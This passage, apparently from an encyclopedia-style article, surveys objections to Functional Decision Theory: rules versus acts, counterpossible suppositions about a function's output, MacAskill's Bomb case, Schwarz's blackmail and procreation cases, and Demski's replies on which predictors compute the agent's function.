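MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that we can evaluate rules and characters as well as acts, and he would use CDT to evaluate all of them. A causal theorist can then say that it is right to be a cooperative person, but that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma. The best rule to have also depends on the world, since nobody should want to follow FDT where people burn its followers at the stake. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, adds that an engineer could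 build agents who follow CDT and still resist blackmail, by making them proud enough to prefer ruin to paying.

Demski replied in comments on MacAskill's post that separating these levels clarifies the argument but doesn't block it. He thinks the best rules should lead to the best acts, and that agents using CDT or EDT would often choose FDT for future problems, while agents using FDT would choose to keep it. But FDT is meant to determine which act is rational now, and a good reason to have acquired a rule isn't obviously a reason to follow it on every occasion. In the toxin puzzle, for example, the agent has already won or lost the money by the time they must decide whether to drink.

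### Supposing that a function had another output

Which act the agent's function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, so asking what would follow if it returned a different act means supposing something impossible, such as 6,288 + 1,048 not equaling 7,336. Levinstein and Soares concede that there is no full theory of such suppositions, but they say the right answers are clear in their own examples.

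Schwarz doubts that the missing theory is only a detail. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if the function had returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be both empty and full. The agent's probabilities would be incoherent, because she would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that it rules out. It is also unclear whether the function's outputs for other problems would stay the same if its output for this one were different. If not, FDT might recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses A in this problem, which is at least possible. David Gauthier and Justin Fisher had already proposed theories based on dispositions.

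Demski agrees that the difficulty is serious, and says it would seem damning if another approach could avoid it. He doesn't think one can, because a computer program that uses CDT or EDT may also be able to prove what it will do, and must then consider acts that it provably won't perform. He mentions a simple model in which a deterministic agent counts an outcome as possible if she can't prove otherwise, and logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. But so far researchers have only used logical induction to define something closer to EDT.

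The forum post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026) rejects the claim that CDT has the same problem. It argues that CDT doesn't hold fixed the initial conditions that determine the agent's act, so she never has to imagine them leading to one act while she performs another. This is disputable, because CDT is supposed to hold fixed whatever doesn't causally depend on her act, and that includes the initial conditions. Ahmed's objection about deterministic laws relies on this point. Even if the post is right, it shows only that CDT is better off than FDT on this point, and FDT still needs its own account.

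Recent work has made some counterfactuals more precise, but not those about what would follow if a mathematical function had another output. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) defines EDT and CDT with structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on others. He proposes a "personal decision theory", under which an agent maximizes a subjective model of her own counterfactual utility. He scores a theory by what would happen if someone enforced it across a population, for example through education, and shows that his own is optimal under certain assumptions. This score gives a clear meaning to the claim that a decision theory performs well, but a critic who wants to evaluate single acts can still reject it.

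### Choosing a known loss

MacAskill's main counterexample is called Bomb. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the agent would take the right box. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor.

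Under FDT, she should take the left box, because if her function returned "left", so would the simulation, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. MacAskill says that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. He calls this basic requirement Guaranteed Payoffs and says that FDT violates it.

Demski answers that one should judge a policy by the probabilities before the agent looks. Someone who would take the left box even on seeing a bomb will almost never see one. Her policy saves $100 at a risk of 1 in 10²⁴, which is a good bet unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Demski compares her to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. But the gambler can't take his bet back, while the agent can still take the other box. A reason to have committed to the left box in advance is not by itself a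 reason for someone who made no commitment to take it after seeing the bomb.

Another commenter points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, she would take the left box, so a real bomb shows that the predictor made a mistake, and paying is the right choice even under a theory like FDT. If she saw a bomb, the person now looking at it may be the simulation. The commenter was discussing updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. In that theory, preferences are about the world as a whole, so it can't represent someone who cares only about what happens to *her* if she is real.

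In Schwarz's version, which involves a smaller sacrifice, a blackmailer will ruin the agent unless she pays $1, and she knows that nothing like this will happen again. FDT tells her to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane but admits he can't prove it from neutral premises. His case about having children doesn't involve a predictor. The agent knows that a child would make her life miserable, and she believes her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, so it recommends having one. One commenter objected that with a perfect correlation the story leads to an infinite regress of ancestors. Schwarz replied that he meant an imperfect correlation, and that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here.

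### When a predictor computes the same function

A predictor can predict well without computing anything like the agent's decision function. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. He thinks most realistic predictors would work like this, so FDT would usually recommend two-boxing, even though one-boxing was the answer meant to motivate the theory.

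Demski is willing to take both boxes in some of these cases, but he adds that the agent's decision function may partly determine the statistics. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it shaped how both they and the agent now decide. If her function returned a different output, theirs might too. He thinks this effect may be too small to change the forecast. At the usual stakes, however, even a weak dependence could make one-boxing better, since her output only has to change the probability of the million by more than 0.001. Without a theory of how similar two functions must be for their outputs to depend on each other, nobody can say whether the effect is that large.

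It may be unclear which function even a simulation computes. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and vice versa. The two compute the same function if the foreign convention reverses the meaning of the sign, but different functions if the sign means the same in both countries. He concludes that which function a calculator computes depends on how we choose to interpret its symbols. Demski replies that anyone who explains the mind in terms of computation already needs facts about what a system computes, for example to say whether it is suffering.

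MacAskill also objects that a tiny physical change could turn a mere cause of the agent's behavior into a predictor, and so reverse FDT's recommendation. Demski answers that every theory has such thresholds, since a small change can always make one option slightly better than another. But in ordinary cases the options are almost equally good at the threshold, so it matters little which side the agent is on. In MacAskill's case, FDT would go from favoring two boxes by $1,000 to favoring one box by $599,000. A theory in which dependence came in degrees could make the change gradual. Using Spohn's graph doesn't require determining whether two systems compute the same function, but it does require that the agent's decision came early enough to influence the forecast.
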